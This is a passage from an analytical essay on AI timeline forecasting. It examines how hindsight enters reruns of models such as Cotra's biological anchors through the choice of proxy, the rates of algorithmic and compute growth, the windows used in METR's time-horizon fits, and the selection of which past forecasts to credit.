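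Documents from the time suggest that language modelling was not a leading candidate for the proxy. Erdil (2025) gives several examples in *What AI can currently do is not the story*. In 2013 the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne expected computers to do best at problems that people could specify precisely and where success was easy to check. In 2016 Andrew Ng, a prominent machine learning researcher, published a table in the *Harvard Business Review* that listed what AI could do as pairs of inputs and outputs, such as an audio clip and its transcript or an English sentence and its French translation. Erdil points out that the table did not include question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming or mathematics.

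Ng was writing for managers, who wanted to know what they could automate now, so the table is weaker evidence of what researchers expected. But it fits how economists described AI over the next few years. They called AI systems "prediction machines" because the most successful ones learned from labelled examples to predict the labels of new ones. Someone extrapolating from those systems would have expected better classifiers, and image recognition would have been the obvious proxy.

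There is less evidence for 2010. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay about GPT-3, the independent writer Gwern Branwen recalled that someone interested in machine learning in 2010 might have read about networks with one or two million parameters that recognised handwritten digits, or about small neural additions to speech recognisers. He wrote that everyone who believed in deep learning would have fitted into a moderate-sized conference room. Gwern wrote this ten years later, as a convert to scaling, and may have exaggerated the contrast, but Robin Hanson's 2012 forecast is consistent with his account. Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come towards human-level ability in the past 20 years, extrapolated from their answers, and concluded that the rest would take a century or more.

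Erdil concludes that forecasters should start from the computation and data that the brain uses rather than rely on what current systems can do. He may be right about abilities that AI doesn't have yet, where there is no trend to extend. But he chose his examples knowing which forecasts had failed. Cotra mentioned that the brain-based forecasts of the 1990s tended to put human-level AI between 2010 and 2030, and part of that period had already passed when she spoke.

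### Cotra's view of language models had a date too

Cotra's model avoids some of this problem because it starts from the brain, but it still uses the AI systems of its time to convert the brain's speed into an amount of training computation. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, from August 2022, she dated her work on the report to between about May 2019 and July 2020. She therefore started after OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and finished after it published the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020. When she announced the draft, she said she had written most of it before July and had not fully incorporated the feedback since then.

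GPT-2 had surprised many people by how well it wrote after learning only to predict text. This gave a forecaster in 2019 a reason to take seriously the idea that a model could learn general skills from training with a horizon of a single word. In 2021, Cotra told Filan she was forecasting one trained model, "like GPT-3 or something like that", which people would copy and use everywhere.

Someone building the same model in 2016 would have had no such example. The natural candidates for a general learning system were the programs that played Atari and Go, whose horizons were much longer than a word. The forecaster might still have included a one-word horizon, but with less weight, since few people thought that predicting text would lead to anything more general. Using Cotra's 2020 weight would bring hindsight into a 2016 hindcast, even if every other number in the calculation dated from before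 2017.

### From predicting text to passing tests

Language modelling is also convenient for hindcasts because Finnveden connected it to other abilities in December 2020. The connection he made depends heavily on results from that year.

The GPT-3 paper reported how eight language models of different sizes did on tests in 11 categories, such as translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic. OpenAI had trained all eight on 300 billion tokens, far more than was efficient for the small ones, which were therefore unusually good for their size. So extrapolating to larger models by plotting the scores against size would understate how much scores improve with size when each model gets a suitable amount of training data.

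Finnveden used the loss instead. This is a penalty for giving low probability to the token that actually comes next, equal to −ln p if the model gave it probability p, and averaged over a large text. He then proceeded as follows:

1. He rescaled the scores in each category so that 0 meant random guessing and 1 meant the best possible performance.
2. He fitted curves showing how the scores rose as the logarithm of the loss fell. He used straight lines and S-shaped curves, because scores have to level off near the maximum.
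3. He took a scaling law, which predicts the loss from a model's size and the amount of its training data, and worked out the cheapest combination that would reach each loss.
4. He converted that combination into operations (about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens) and then into dollars.

A simpler scaling law, quoted by Gwern from the GPT-3 paper, gives an idea of the numbers:

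L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

L is the loss and C is the training computation in petaflop/s-days. For GPT-3, C was 3,640 and the loss comes to 1.73, which means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 18%. With a thousand times more computation, the loss would fall to 1.24 and the probability would rise to about 29%. Each tenfold increase in computation cuts the loss by about a tenth. Finnveden did not use this version because, for models above about a trillion parameters, it implies that training would need less computation than a single pass through the data.

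Finnveden found that GPT-3 did about as well as the trend in smaller models predicted. Getting close to the best possible scores would take at least a thousand times more computation, costing about $1 billion at 2020 prices. He thought it more likely than not that 100,000 to a million times more would be enough, costing $100 billion to $1 trillion before allowing for better algorithms and cheaper hardware.

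The method assumes that the loss predicts test scores equally well for small models trained on a lot of text and large models trained on less. Finnveden was willing to assume this, but his data covered only eight models, all from the same family. He also noticed that the scores neared their maximum at roughly the median parameter count that Cotra's model gave for a transformative model, and took this as some evidence for her median. The two estimates aren't completely independent, since Cotra also used the neural networks of the time to convert the brain's operations into parameters.

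Nobody could have done this in 2016, because Google researchers published the transformer, the design of all eight models, in 2017. The scaling laws and the GPT-3 results came out in 2020, and METR's time-horizon tests came later still. Many of the other tests' creators kept only questions that an existing language model got wrong, so that the tests would not be too easy. For one test, workers wrote questions to fool a model, the researchers trained a new model on those questions, and the workers then tried to fool the new model. A 2016 hindcast that uses these tests therefore contains information about roughly how good language models would be a few years later.

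### A rate chosen without hindsight

Cotra, a careful forecaster who did not yet know the outcome, thought of a transformative model as something like GPT-3. But she measured algorithmic progress on image recognition rather than language models, because image recognition was where she could find a measurement.

The measurement came from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Hernandez and Brown. Machine learning researchers usually report that a new system scores higher than the last, but the gain can come from better algorithms, more computation or both. To separate the two, the paper held the score constant at the level reached in 2012 by AlexNet, the network that set off the deep learning boom. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time. Hernandez and Brown retrained six leading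 image models from 2012 to 2019 until each reached this level and counted the operations.

The 2019 model needed about 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet. Over seven years, that is a gain of about 1.7 times a year (44^(1/7) ≈ 1.7), in line with the 16-month halving time given earlier. They also found that the time to solve a standard set of optimisation problems on fixed hardware halved about every 13 months between 1996 and 2017.

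Cotra thought progress towards a transformative model would be slower than this. Image recognition is a narrow problem with a clear score that large groups of researchers can work directly on improving. Nobody could do this for a transformative model that did not exist yet, so any improvement would have to come from work on other tasks. Such a model might also depend on progress in several areas at once, such as vision, language and movement. She therefore assumed the requirement would halve only every two or three years for most anchors, a gain of 1.3 to 1.4 times a year. She admitted she had done "very little research" on this part of her forecasting model, and expected many readers to change her assumption.

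Epoch AI later estimated a threefold yearly gain for frontier AI models. Astral Codex Ten attributes the difference to algorithms improving faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. By 2019 researchers had found most of the large efficiency gains at AlexNet's level of performance, but many remained at the frontier. Measured rates can differ by a factor of ten depending on the difficulty of the task. Cotra had sensible reasons for lowering the rate, but the adjustment was in the wrong direction.

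Over a decade the difference is enormous.

| Rate of algorithmic progress | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Halving every 36 months (slow end of the older evidence) | 10 times |
| Halving every 24 months (fast end of Cotra's assumption for most anchors) | 32 times |
| Halving every 16 months (ImageNet) | 180 times |
| Halving every 13 months (fast end of the older evidence) | 600 times |
| Tripling every year (frontier models, estimated later) | 59,000 times |

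The older evidence, available in 2016, is Grace's 2013 survey as Cotra's colleague read it. Even its fast end gives a gain about one hundredth of the later estimate. In the simplified calculation, the unadjusted ImageNet rate moves the forecast from 2043 to 2039, while tripling every year gives 2034. So an analyst who reruns the model as of 2016 with the frontier rate will get a forecast that agrees much better with what has happened since, but the improvement will come from a measurement that nobody could have made in 2016.

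The language figure also depends on what one measures. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks a factor of 3 a year is too low for "catch-up" progress, the fall in the cost of matching a level of ability that some system has already reached. He puts this at a factor of 10 to 30 a year. Estimates based only on the main training stage leave out savings from later training and from having small models learn from large ones, while estimates based on the cost of reaching a benchmark score are too high. An analyst who knows the outcome can therefore choose among several language figures, as well as between language and images.

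### Did anybody see it coming?

Some people did back scaling early, and a well-informed forecaster might have listened to them. Gwern names Moravec, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, and Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who both worked at OpenAI. He describes them as connectionists, or believers in neural networks, whom most of the field dismissed as fanatics. For a 2016 hindcast, it matters whether their evidence dates from before 2017 and was about language.

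Moravec's prediction is old enough, but it was about hardware and gives no reason to prefer language to vision or robotics. In 1998 he forecast that computers rivalling a human would become affordable in the 2020s, and that AI would progress much faster over the next 50 years than it had over the last. Legg's expectations also go back to at least 2009, when he was helping to found DeepMind. Yet by Gwern's own account, DeepMind believed it still had to find the right algorithms piece by piece, and tested many of them on games. A forecaster who had listened to Legg would probably have picked Atari games as the proxy. Gwern also quotes Sutskever in favour of giving a system more computation and data, but that remark is from 2019.

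Some of the older papers that Gwern cites are about language. He cites Banko and Brill (2001) and Brants and colleagues (2007) as examples of how a method that does worse on a small amount of data can do better on a large amount. The closest to the modern idea is a 2011 paper by Collobert and colleagues, who started from Claude Shannon's estimate that people can predict English text with 0.6 to 1.3 bits of uncertainty per character. Simple programs that count short sequences of characters had reached 1.46 bits. They asked whether a system could learn grammar and facts about the world by closing this gap of about 0.2 bits.

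The idea that predicting text might teach a system about the world was in print before 2016, so a hindcast from that year should include language modelling among its proxies. But Collobert and colleagues asked a question and did not forecast when anyone would answer it. Hestness and colleagues at Baidu published an early study of scaling in 2017, too late for a 2016 hindcast to use.

Gwern knew of no one who had predicted quantitatively that this would happen where it did. He also cites an extrapolation from neural networks of the early 2010s, according to which language models would need 10 to 20 more years of research to match people at predicting text. Gwern himself had never been very convinced by the argument that good text prediction requires understanding, and shortly before GPT-3 he suspected that the gains from larger models were beginning to fade.

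In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern recalled that the GPT-3 paper met with "much scoffing" in May 2020, but that half a year later researchers were saying they had predicted it all along and that one could get the result just by extrapolating. This is one observer's impression, and Gwern was pleased to have been right, but it is a good reason not to set a proxy's weight for 2016 by asking people today what they believed then.

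### Running every proxy

A fairer hindcast starts with a list of the proxies that people defended in writing before the vantage date. The analyst runs the model separately for each proxy, using only the data available at that date, and weights the results by how plausible people found each proxy at the time. Counts of papers, research budgets and surveys from that year could help set the weights. The analyst publishes the result for every proxy as well as the weighted average.

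For example, suppose the vantage date is the end of 2016, and the target is whether a single system will be able to translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic by the end of 2020, without separate training for each. Suppose also that the model gives this a 60% probability with language modelling as the proxy and 10% with each of the other five. If language modelling gets 10% of the weight, the forecast is

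0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 10% = 15%

An analyst who ran only the language version would report that the method gave 60% to something that then happened, which would make it look six times better than a rival that gave 10%. The weighted forecast looks only one and a half times better than the rival.

People will disagree about the right weight for language modelling, but in this example that matters less than whether the other proxies are included at all. The forecast is 12.5% if language modelling gets 5% of the weight and 22.5% if it gets 25%. Even an analyst who thinks 2016 forecasters should have paid far more attention to language would have to give it nearly all the weight to get near 60%.

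The separate results also show that five of the six versions gave a low probability to what happened, which is not visible in the average alone. No weighting of the versions can justify using the rate of tripling every year in this hindcast, because nobody had measured that rate by 2016. Language modelling was a possible proxy then, but the language version would have to use the slower rates known at the time, or a wide range around them.

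## How do anchors, spending and growth rates carry hindsight into a rerun?

After choosing a proxy, an analyst still has to decide how much computation advanced AI would need, how fast spending would rise and which years of data to extrapolate. A forecaster at the vantage date could have defended several answers to each question, but the analyst knows which ones turned out well.

### Speed or total computation

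The analyst first has to decide what to count. Moravec, Kurzweil and, around 2000, Shane Legg based their hardware-parity forecasts on a machine's operations per second, whereas biological anchors uses the number of operations in a whole training run.

The two approaches can start from the same estimate of the brain's computing speed and still reach very different requirements. If the brain runs at 10^15 operations per second, hardware parity needs one machine of that speed. If training takes 10^34 operations, the same machine would have to run for about 300 billion years. In 2010, a forecaster who wanted to base AI timelines on the brain could find several published examples that used hardware parity. Moravec had revised his date from 2010 in his 1988 forecast to 2040 in his 1999 one.

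Training computation became a standard measure after 2010. The earliest study of its growth cited in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) is an OpenAI analysis from 2018. The 2022 paper's own series covers 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. Many of the original papers did not state how much computation they used, so Sevilla and colleagues estimated it from details such as the hardware and the hours it ran, using methods from the OpenAI analysis. A forecaster in 2010 could in principle have done the same, but had no published series to extend.

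A rerun from 2010 that plots training computation uses hindsight to choose its main variable. The choice of target makes this hard to see, because the older approach, a model based on hardware speed, doesn't forecast the largest training run. If the analyst scores only that target, the comparison excludes the older approach.

### Reweighting the anchors

Cotra's model has six anchors, which she weighted by judgement. The table below shows how much those weights affect the forecast dates. The lifetime and evolution requirements are the medians in Epoch AI's guide. The other requirements and all the weights are illustrative round numbers, not Cotra's, though most of the weight is on the neural network anchors, as in her model. The dates come from the simplified calculation used earlier, with spending capped at $1 trillion, which it reaches in 2045.

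| Anchor | Operations required | Example weight | Year affordable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 2028 |
| Neural network, feedback after a second | 10^31 | 25% | 2035 |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% | 2040 |
| Neural network, feedback after 17 minutes | 10^34 | 30% | 2043 |
| Neural network, feedback after 12 days | 10^37 | 20% | 2054 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2071 |

The full model combines probability distributions, but a weighted average of the exponents is enough to show the effect. With these weights, the average is 34.15, which gives a date of 2043.

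An analyst today knows that systems trained to predict the next word became useful for a very wide range of work, so long feedback times and the evolution anchor may seem excessive. Dropping the evolution anchor and scaling up the other weights moves the date to 2041. Putting 10% on the lifetime anchor, 60% on one-second feedback and 30% on 17-minute feedback moves it to 2037. A forecaster in 2016 who had just watched AlphaGo win might have expected advanced AI to learn from long games. That forecaster could have put 10% on one-second feedback, 30% on 17 minutes, 40% on 12 days and 20% on evolution, which gives 2051. The 14-year gap between 2037 and 2051 comes entirely from the weights, since all three versions use the same assumptions about the brain, hardware, spending and algorithms.

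Some arguments for lower requirements predate the recent evidence. Karnofsky reported in 2021 that the technical reviewers of Cotra's report found its treatment of task length the most contentious part, and that some of them thought it too conservative. He also considered the evolution anchor very conservative, because machine learning can make progress much faster than natural selection. A rerun as of 2021 could use these views, but a rerun as of 2016 could use similar arguments only if somebody had already made them.

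Hindsight about the anchors can also make a rerun's date later. A brain performing 10^15 operations per second would total about 6 × 10^23 in 18 years, and Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor is more than 10,000 times higher. By 2020, her argument that cheap training runs had not produced transformative AI was some evidence against requirements even near 10^23, since GPT-3 had used about half of the 18-year total. But the largest runs by 2010 had used roughly a billionth of that total. Runs of that size gave a forecaster in 2010 no evidence against a requirement of 10^23 or 10^24 operations, so the forecaster should have left more probability there than Cotra did.

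A hindcast of the largest training run doesn't test the requirement. An analyst could therefore use weights heavily influenced by hindsight, report that the model had forecast training computation well, and then present its date for transformative AI as if the hindcast had supported it.

### A millionfold rise, seen from 2010

Growth rates are easier to check. Sevilla and colleagues fitted straight lines to the logarithm of training computation against publication date. Computation doubled every 21.3 months (95% confidence interval 17 to 29) among 19 systems from before 2010, and every 5.7 months among 72 systems from 2010 to 2022. The later group excludes the very largest models, which they treated as a separate trend.

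The paper's abstract rounds these doubling times to 20 and 6 months, while its conclusion gives 18 months for the earlier period. A millionfold rise is about 20 doublings, which take 33 years at 20 months each and 10 years at 6 months each. The unrounded figures give 35 and 9.5 years, and the 18-month figure gives 30. The rounding makes little difference compared with the gap between the two periods.

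The old trend badly underestimates the compute used to train GPT-3. The line through the record-setting systems before 2010 ends at about 3 × 10^14 operations, with a doubling time of 19.9 months. Eleven more years at that rate would have multiplied compute by about 100, so the largest run in 2020 would have used 3 × 10^16 operations. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23, ten million times more.

An analyst who uses the later doubling time of 5.7 months instead gets 3 × 10^21, still about 100 times too low. Around late 2015, beginning with AlphaGo, a few companies started training models 10 to 100 times larger than the existing trend implied. To hit the target from 2010, the analyst therefore has to know about that jump as well as the faster growth.

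The fitted trend would not have helped a forecaster in 2010 see the change coming. When Sevilla and colleagues extended the early period to include 2010 and 2011, the doubling time fell only from 21.3 to 19.6 months. But there were other signs. Researchers had been training neural networks on graphics processors since the mid-2000s, and participants in a 2009 workshop on speech recognition had argued that the field would need deep networks. A well-informed forecaster might have given faster growth some probability, but could not have estimated from the data how much faster it would be.

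Hindsight enters when the analyst, knowing that there were two eras, decides to treat the years after 2010 separately. The exact boundary hardly matters, because fits that start in 2010 and in 2012 give doubling times of 5.6 and 5.7 months.

### The same rise, seen from 2016

The faster growth could be measured by the end of 2016. Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 5.3 months (interval 3.9 to 8.5) using 20 systems from 2010 to 2016, and 7.2 months (interval 3.1 to 11.9) using only the seven that set records. A millionfold rise would take about 9 years at the first rate and 12 at the second. Both are close to the ten years the later data imply, so a forecaster in 2016 who had these figures would have done far better than one in 2010.

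However, no one published such figures until 2018, and the systems in the later dataset were included partly because other researchers later cited them heavily. The forecaster would also have had to decide whether companies would keep paying for larger training runs. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed, and the computation used in training runs doubles every 7.2 months, spending on the largest run must grow about 2.4-fold a year, or about a thousandfold in eight years.

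A forecaster in 2016 had little evidence about spending beyond the fact that Google's DeepMind had just paid for a system far above the trend. Sevilla and colleagues quote estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero in 2017, $12 million for DeepMind's StarCraft system in 2019 and $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020, but all three estimates date from 2020, and the paper warns that they are rough. They also fall over time, even though GPT-3 used more computation than AlphaGo Zero, so they don't obviously suggest that spending was rising.

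That system could have been a one-off. The trend line through record-setting systems before AlphaGo ends at about 3 × 10^18 operations, while the trend line through the large models that started with AlphaGo begins at about 4 × 10^21. The next table uses each value as the normal size of the largest training run at the end of 2016 and extends it by three and a half years to GPT-3.

| Assumption about growth | AlphaGo was a one-off | AlphaGo began a new trend |
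|---|---|---|
| Spending stays flat, hardware gets cheaper | 8 × 10^18 | 1 × 10^22 |
| Spending doubles every two years | 3 × 10^19 | 4 × 10^22 |
| Computation doubles every 7.2 months | 2 × 10^20 | 2 × 10^23 |
| Computation doubles every 5.3 months | 7 × 10^20 | 1 × 10^24 |

The eight forecasts span a factor of about 120,000. Training GPT-3 took 3 × 10^23 operations, so the forecast with a new trend and a doubling time of 7.2 months is almost exactly right. An analyst could report that forecast and truthfully say that each input describes the world before 2017. But the analyst could not have known in 2016 that AlphaGo was the start of a new trend.

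Sevilla and colleagues report that they first decided by eye which systems belonged to the large-scale trend, then chose a statistical threshold that picked out those systems. They acknowledge that other interpretations are possible. They prefer two trends to one partly because two trends better fit what happened after 2017. That is a sensible way to analyse data in 2022, but it makes the resulting trends unsuitable for a 2016 rerun.

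A forecaster in 2018 would have had OpenAI's overestimate of growth in training compute, a doubling every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. Extending that rate from AlphaGo Zero for two and a half years predicts a largest training run more than 200 times the size of GPT-3. The later estimate for large models, a doubling every 9.9 months, predicts a run only about four times the size of GPT-3, but it was not available in 2018.

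### METR's time-horizon series

METR publishes fits to its time-horizon series from several starting years, so anyone can see how much the window matters.

To measure a time horizon, METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, usually by paying people to do it against the clock. AI systems then attempt the same tasks several times each, and METR fits a curve relating a system's chance of success to the human time:

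p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the system's time horizon and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of one hour and β equal to 1, a system has a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task, 80% for a 15-minute task and 20% for a four-hour task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) treats this formula as a form of item-response theory, which exam boards use to place questions and candidates on one scale, with human time as the measure of a question's difficulty.

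The horizon measures how hard the tasks are for people, not how long an AI system can work unattended. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that horizons on other kinds of valuable work probably differ by several orders of magnitude.

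METR published the first version of the series in March 2025, with systems going back to GPT-2 in 2019. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no existing test was both easy enough to register GPT-2 and hard enough to challenge the systems of 2025, so METR combined three sets of tasks. One set consists of 66 new tasks that take a person between one and 30 seconds. A hindcast from 2020 or 2022 that uses this series relies on a measure that did not exist then and was designed by people who knew which kinds of system it would need to measure.

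METR (2026) released a larger set of 228 tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. It gave these doubling times:

| Systems included | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year on the new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6 times |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

Changing the tasks alone shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, partly because it would have had to rework the software that lets such old models use tools. The fit to data since 2019 therefore combines old estimates for those three models with new estimates for the rest. A hindcast from the end of 2025 should use the original column, since the new estimates did not exist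 yet.

### The correction of March 2026

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The software was meant to choose the h and β that best matched each system's results, but it also penalised large values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat. A strong system succeeds at most of the tasks it attempts, so a flatter curve has to reach 50% at a longer task length to match those successes, and the estimated horizon is too long. For weak systems, it is too short. The mistake therefore exaggerated the growth between old and new systems. METR (2026) reported that the correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less.

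The trend itself changed little. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* lists METR's fitted doubling times from a later results file as about 188 days over the whole period and 129 days since 2023. That file also includes newer systems, so the small change reflects both the correction and the new data.

Other choices matter more for the latest systems than the mistake did. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, at about 12 hours. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduces this to just over seven hours. Counting the model's few failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes lowers the 12-hour estimate to nine hours, even though the results are better, because the curve no longer has to be shallow enough to allow for those failures. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours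 for the 12-hour figure and concludes that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months might be a statistical artefact.

### Starting the line at the bend

Someone who knows when a trend changed slope will be tempted to start the fit there. Suppose an analyst reruns a forecast from January 2026, starting from the 320-minute horizon that Time Horizon 1.1 gave Claude Opus 4.5. The target is the best horizon about nine months after that model's release in November 2025. A trend fitted to data from 2019 onward forecasts 14 hours, one fitted from 2023 forecasts 23 hours and one fitted from 2024 forecasts 45 hours.

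Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) updated METR's chart on 20 November 2026. Citing The Information, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the fit from 2024 was the closest of the three. The comparison is loose because METR had added much longer tasks by then, and it considered anything above 16 hours unreliable on the old ones.

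METR published all three doubling times in January, so it didn't choose one after the fact, but an analyst who hindcasts from January today using only the fit from 2024 does. Weighting the three fits equally gives a forecast of about 24 hours, which is less impressive but closer to what someone without a strong view in January should have forecast.

At least one person close to the data did not base forecasts on the fastest growth rate. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR staff member, describes forecasts made when the best measured horizon was about five hours. The growth rate from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Within a month, the author found the forecasts "much too conservative".

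There were also good reasons to distrust the short window. *METR Time Horizons*, a reader's commentary on the January update, points out that METR's original suggestion of a faster trend from 2024 rested on only six data points. It also predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. Another critique, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, notes that the measurements are too noisy to separate GPT-4 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a clearly better model released 15 months later. With this much noise, a trend that is clear over six years may not be detectable over one.

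A forecaster can also justify a window by something other than how well it fits. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the doubling time since 2023 because people began applying frontier AI systems to research tasks then, and its model is about that use. The reason would have been just as good if growth had slowed. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends fits from both 2019 and 2023 to avoid relying on one window. It also fits the trend to systems released before a break linked to AI coding agents and checks the result against later systems. This check is useful, though the cut-off could be placed there only after the break was visible.

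A comparison period can carry the same bias. In a study of progress inside Anthropic, METR estimated that by October 2026 the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR warned growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, part of the measured speed-up comes from the choice of baseline.

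Like the starting year, the choice of systems and curve can carry hindsight into a rerun. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) fits its trend only to the 10 systems, out of 32 in METR's data, whose names contain "gpt". *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fits S-shaped curves to METR's data instead of an exponential and forecasts a plateau in the near future. Its curves fit the past data more closely than METR's exponential, but they also have more parameters, which makes a close fit easier. In the November update, the exponential trend was still intact, so the plateau had not appeared nine months later. An analyst rerunning the forecast now would naturally leave out the S-shaped curve, although a paper defended it in early 2026.

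### Letting the data choose the bend

One response is to search for the break with a fixed rule. *TasteVal* (2026), a study of how well AI systems judge research ideas, does this for its own measure of progress:

1. Take every model's release date that leaves at least three models on each side as a possible break.
2. Fit one line to the models before that date and another to those after it.
3. Compare the two lines with a single line through all the models, using a standard statistic that rises as the two lines fit better.
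4. Put the break where the statistic is highest.

Treating the date chosen by the search as known would still make the result look too certain. *TasteVal* therefore repeats the search on each of 1,000 resampled versions of the data, so that the interval for the recent doubling time reflects uncertainty about when the break happened. Fixing the date at 11 December 2025 narrows that interval to 2.3–4.8 months. Most published doubling times "since 2024" also use a fixed date.

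Even a formal search for a change in growth rate can be inconclusive. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one scale and finds that the best fit has a break in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast. That is just below the threshold of 2 that the study had set for detecting an acceleration. The timing agrees with the bend in METR's series, which makes a real change around then more likely, but its size is still uncertain.

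For a hindcast, the analyst must also stop the search for breaks at the vantage date. A rule that needs three models on each side of a break can't find it until three models have come out after it. In mid-2024, the rule would have given almost no evidence of a bend in April of that year, so a forecaster following it would have extended the older, slower line.

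## What is hidden when failed models and variants are left out?

A fixed rule for finding breaks limits how an analyst can adjust a model, but it doesn't affect why the analyst picked that model. Hindcasts usually feature the latest version of a model that people still find interesting. Failed models and earlier versions have dropped out, much as closed funds drop out of a database, and readers cannot tell how many there were.

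### One history, two verdicts

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the research group behind AI 2027, published a new forecasting model and reviewed the alternatives. It thought forecasts based on the brain's computing power had a "surprisingly good track record". Its examples were Moravec's dates of 2010 and then 2040, and the forecasts of Kurzweil and Legg, who around 2000 both expected human-level AI in the late 2020s. It thought these held up well compared with what other people at the time would probably have said.

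None of these forecasts had come true by October 2026. Moravec's first date has passed and the rest are still to come. The forecasts look good mainly because they are close to the dates the AI Futures Project itself now expects, around 2030. If human-level AI arrives in 2060, Kurzweil and Legg will have been about 30 years too early. The praise therefore depends on another forecast, and someone who expects human-level AI much later has little reason to share it.

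Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since around 2000, drew the opposite conclusion from the same history in a 2021 essay. He treated Moravec's 2010 date as an early failure of the method and Cotra's report as the latest attempt to make it work. He mainly objected that brains and computer programs use computation in very different ways, so the amount a brain uses is a poor guide to how much an AI will need until somebody knows how to build one. Karnofsky replied that the biological anchors were more useful for bounding the date than for pinpointing it.

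Yudkowsky's count is also biased. Until human-level AI exists, even a method whose forecasts are spread evenly around the true date will have produced only failures, because only its early forecasts will have come due. The AI Futures Project makes the opposite mistake when it counts forecasts that haven't come due as successes.

If a patient is still alive when a study ends, medical researchers normally record that the patient survived at least until then, and don't guess the date of death. Similarly, we know that Moravec's first forecast was at least 16 years too early, and we don't yet know the error in Kurzweil's.

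### Who else belongs on the list

The three names also leave out others who used the brain as a yardstick, such as Alan Turing in 1950. He cited estimates that the brain could store between 10^10 and 10^15 binary digits, and guessed that a computer with 10^9 would be enough to play his imitation game. He expected that in about 50 years such a computer could pass as human with 30% of questioners after a five-minute conversation. Programs that could do this reliably arrived only in the 2020s.

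| Forecaster | Published | Date forecast | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing (imitation game only) | 1950 | About 2000 | Missed by over 20 years |
| Moravec | 1988 | 2010 | At least 16 years too early |
| Moravec | 1999 | 2040 | Open |
| Kurzweil | About 2000 | Late 2020s | Open |
| Legg | About 2000 | Late 2020s | Open |
| Cotra | 2020 | 2050 (median) | Open |
| Davidson | 2023 | 2040 | Open |

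The last row is Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which sets its requirement the way Cotra did and also accounts for AI systems speeding up AI research. According to the AI Futures Project, the same model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s when run with more recent data on computation and algorithms. Anyone who credits the method with the newer date should also list the 2040 forecast.

The table covers only one method, and many forecasters relied instead on their general impression of the field. Herbert Simon, for example, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within 20 years. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction. They also reported that experts' forecasts looked much like everyone else's, but Katja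 Grace of the research group AI Impacts later traced that finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

Even this collection is not a random sample. AI Impacts expects people to publish early dates more often than late ones, and estimated that this moves the median by less than a decade. Luke Muehlhauser's 2016 review for Open Philanthropy found that early excitement about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people often exaggerate how widespread it was. After 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. So there are few forecasts from around 1990 or 2000 to compare with those of Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg, and the AI Futures Project had to judge what the three men's contemporaries "probably" would have said.

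A fair denominator would include every forecast that used a given method and appeared before a cut-off date, including forgotten ones. It would count both of Moravec's dates and the forecasts of people who expected AI to take a century or more, such as Hanson in 2012. The comparison should also include a forecaster who always says "in about 20 years", since so many people predicted that.

On that comparison, Kurzweil and Legg deserve some credit. A forecast of "in 20 years" made in 2000 has already been wrong for six years, while Kurzweil and Legg looked almost 30 years ahead. But a forecast of 2100 made in 2000 hasn't been proven wrong either, and among this many forecasts some would fall close to the true date by luck, as with the useless variants discussed earlier. The record is a reason to include brain-based forecasts in a hindcast, but it is too thin to show that they work better than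 other methods.

### A curve that reaches infinity

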